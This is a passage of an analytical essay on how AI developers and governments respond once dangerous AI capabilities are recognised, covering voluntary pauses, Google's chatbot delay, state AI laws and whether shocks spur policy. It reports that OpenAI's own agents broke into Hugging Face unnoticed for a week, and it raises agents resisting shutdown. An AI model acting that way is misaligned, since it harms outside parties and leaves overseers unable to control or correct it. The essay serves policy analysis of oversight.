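Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he was worried about the move away from sharp thresholds because danger could then rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A more basic objection is that a promise to pause matters only when a company has a strong reason not to, and that reason is strongest when a rival is close behind. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have a lead it considered large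 enough to pause.

If one company stops and four continue, AI capabilities may advance almost as fast. But every company can make this argument about the others, which leaves them all in a prisoner's dilemma. The old promise was a small attempt to escape that dilemma, but it ended before anyone could see whether it worked.

The newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Less than five months later OpenAI began the first of its two pauses, and in November Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Companies' promises turned out to be a poor guide to what they did. Promises are still useful, because outsiders can compare them with a company's conduct and object when the company breaks them. Outsiders have no such standard for judging a spontaneous pause, which the company starts and ends when it chooses.

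### Google before ChatGPT

Recognition can also fail to change a decision when the new ability is an opportunity. Google described a chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and showed the public LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. All three systems rely on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google's engineers had invented.

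According to The Wall Street Journal, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two engineers who had worked on Google's chatbots, pressed the company to let outsiders use them. Executives refused because the chatbots did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded their own chatbot company.

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting two weeks later, CNBC reported, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose if something went wrong. People expected Google's answers to be true, but these models often invented facts. Dean said that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up.

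Google's leaders therefore knew what their models could do, but they had apparently not foreseen how many people would want a chatbot even if it was unreliable. ChatGPT's success also surprised OpenAI's staff. Neither company could have learned of this demand from a capability test. OpenAI discovered it by releasing the product, which was less risky for a company with little reputation to lose. Google also had a financial reason to wait, although its leaders stressed accuracy. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a product that answered questions directly could have reduced that income.

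Competition quickly changed Google's decision about releasing a chatbot. The company opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT appeared and 22 months after demonstrating LaMDA. Google's worry about mistakes had been reasonable. Bard's first advertisement contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

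Whether Google was wrong to wait depends on whose interests count. Google lost its lead in a product it could have launched first. Users went without a tool many found useful, but they were also spared a chatbot that its makers considered unsafe. By March 2023, waiting had become more damaging to Google, although its models had not become trustworthy.

### How long governments took

Governments have to persuade more people before they can act, and most laws allow time to comply. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months after the vote and just over 12 months after the signing. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows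 more than twentyfold between the vote and that date, and eightfold between the signing and that date.

California was faster once it had agreed on a law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on 1 January 2026. But he had vetoed a stricter bill exactly a year earlier, so the argument over what the law should contain took much longer than putting it into force.

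| Law | Signing to effect | Growth in horizon over that time, if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | About 3 months | 1.7 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | Just over 12 months | About 8 times |

In the earlier example, the government needed five months to bring a rule into force after recognising a capability. California took no longer than that, counting from the governor's signature, but both states took longer counting from when legislators first accepted that there was a problem. Both laws make companies disclose their plans and incidents, which could help a state react sooner next time, but neither responds to a particular capability. Companies would still decide most of what happened when a model crossed a threshold.

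Mythos gave the US government a clearer prompt to act. Build Fast with AI wrote in mid-May that the model had led the Trump administration to consider overseeing frontier models before release. Notifying the government was still voluntary in August. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release, a White House official said that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing the model, and Fortune (2026) reports that the government was among the first testers with full access to its cyber abilities.

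Officials could examine Astra before the public did because OpenAI invited them. A company that didn't want its model examined could presumably have released it without asking them. The White House accord of late September also relied on voluntary cooperation. Nearly six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the federal government had better access to new models, but there was still no law requiring developers to submit them for testing.

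President Trump knew about the warnings. The Los Angeles Times reports that he considers fears about AI overblown, and that he said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A better evaluation of Mythos or Astra might not have changed his mind on either point.

Congress reacted faster to the attack on Hugging Face, at least in proposing legislation. Within ten days of OpenAI's admission, members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website quotes him as wanting it passed by the end of the year. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

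### Whether a shock will make governments act

Many people who want stronger AI policy accept that it has little chance now but expect a dramatic event to change that. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that they should not rely on one. He wrote it before the incidents of 2026.

He thinks the shock may never come in a useful form. If developers' safeguards stop amateurs but not a determined, well-funded group, there may be no small disasters before a large one. Near misses rarely make national news. Unemployment may rise so gradually, with each year's graduates finding slightly fewer jobs, that no month stands out until the damage is severe.

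People may also fail to connect a disaster with AI. A cyber attack that used AI could look like the work of skilled criminals, and investigators might need months to discover AI's role. Serious discussion of whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory began only after the pandemic had killed millions. By the time a similarly delayed inquiry traced a disaster to AI, politicians would have moved on and the models would have improved again. Leicht recommends investing in ways to identify AI's part in crimes and accidents while people are still paying attention.

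Even a shock that everyone recognises could lead to the wrong policy. Leicht compares this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France completed in the 1930s in response to German rearmament, which the German army went around in 1940. The first AI scandal might involve a faked video that causes a stock market panic. Legislators would then write rules on faked videos, take positions and perhaps consider the matter settled, so a later, more relevant event would have less effect. He thinks the first shock matters most and that policy groups should form alliances with unions and others whose issue might get the attention.

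There is some historical evidence that shocks change decisions more than information alone does. Americans had heard about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the Soviet missile test of August 1957 without much alarm. Officials learned little new about Soviet rockets when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik that October, but the launch made the public care. Eleven months later, Congress passed a law that put large sums into science education.

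The drug thalidomide is a closer comparison, because the United States mostly escaped the harm. In July 1962 American newspapers reported that a government reviewer had kept the drug off the market while it was causing severe birth defects in Europe. A senator had been struggling to pass a bill on the drug industry, and less than three months after the reports, the president signed a strengthened version. A near miss was enough to get the law passed, although it helped that a bill already existed.

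Both examples also support part of Leicht's warning. Sputnik led to a race, and an AI shock blamed on a foreign power could do the same. The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but the new law is best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work. Supporters of this valuable reform had wanted it before the scandal, and they got the votes to pass it because of the scandal.

The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits Leicht's argument. It caused little reported lasting damage, yet it received enormous attention, prompted a bill within days and led OpenAI to stop some training. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, people also learned that AI was responsible, because the company that owned the agents could trace their actions and chose to admit what they had done. A criminal group would do neither, so Leicht's worry about slow attribution remains.

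His concern about badly aimed responses looks better founded. OpenAI was able to shut down its training service on the day it discovered the attack, but for a week it did not know that its own agents were responsible. A law guaranteeing an off switch would not have helped it find out sooner. Such a law could still be useful if a developer has no working off switch or if agents resist being stopped, but better monitoring would have made more difference in July.

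People who hope for a shock would therefore benefit from having a proposal ready that covers more than the latest incident. A rule that required monitoring and rapid reporting, and included a power to suspend a model, would have addressed both the delay in July and the lack of any duty to consult the government about Astra. Writing the rule beforehand would not guarantee that it passes, but the thalidomide case suggests it could save a lot of time.

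### What stands in the way after recognition

Much of the delay before OpenAI's pauses occurred because the company did not yet know there was a problem. It did not know what its agents had done until 20 July, and in September it wrongly believed that its filters would keep a model offline. Once it understood each problem, it acted within hours or days.

The people involved in several of the slower decisions already knew about the capability. Google had working chatbots, and Anthropic changed its pledge while expecting more powerful models. Their leaders disagreed with others about what followed from this, and acting differently would have risked Google's reputation if it released too early and Anthropic's competitive position if it paused. In Washington, the president doubted that the danger was serious and also wanted to stay ahead of China.

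Competing interests therefore seem to be the more common obstacle once a capability is recognised, though they are hard to separate from honest disagreement. An executive who says a pause would only help competitors may also doubt that the model is dangerous. Google's leaders may have believed everything they said about accuracy and still have been influenced by search revenue.

The cases above probably also make developers look more responsive than they are, because developers are more likely to announce that they paused a model than that they saw a worrying result and carried on. OpenAI says it will slow or stop whenever it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, and cites its summer pause as proof. That pause is evidence that the company is willing to stop, but nobody outside it knows how often its staff considered stopping and decided against it.

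The two obstacles need different remedies. A company that continues only because its rivals do might accept a rule that binds them all, as Amodei says he would. A president who believes the danger is exaggerated would see no reason to support such a rule, and it could become law only if he changed his mind or Congress overrode his veto.
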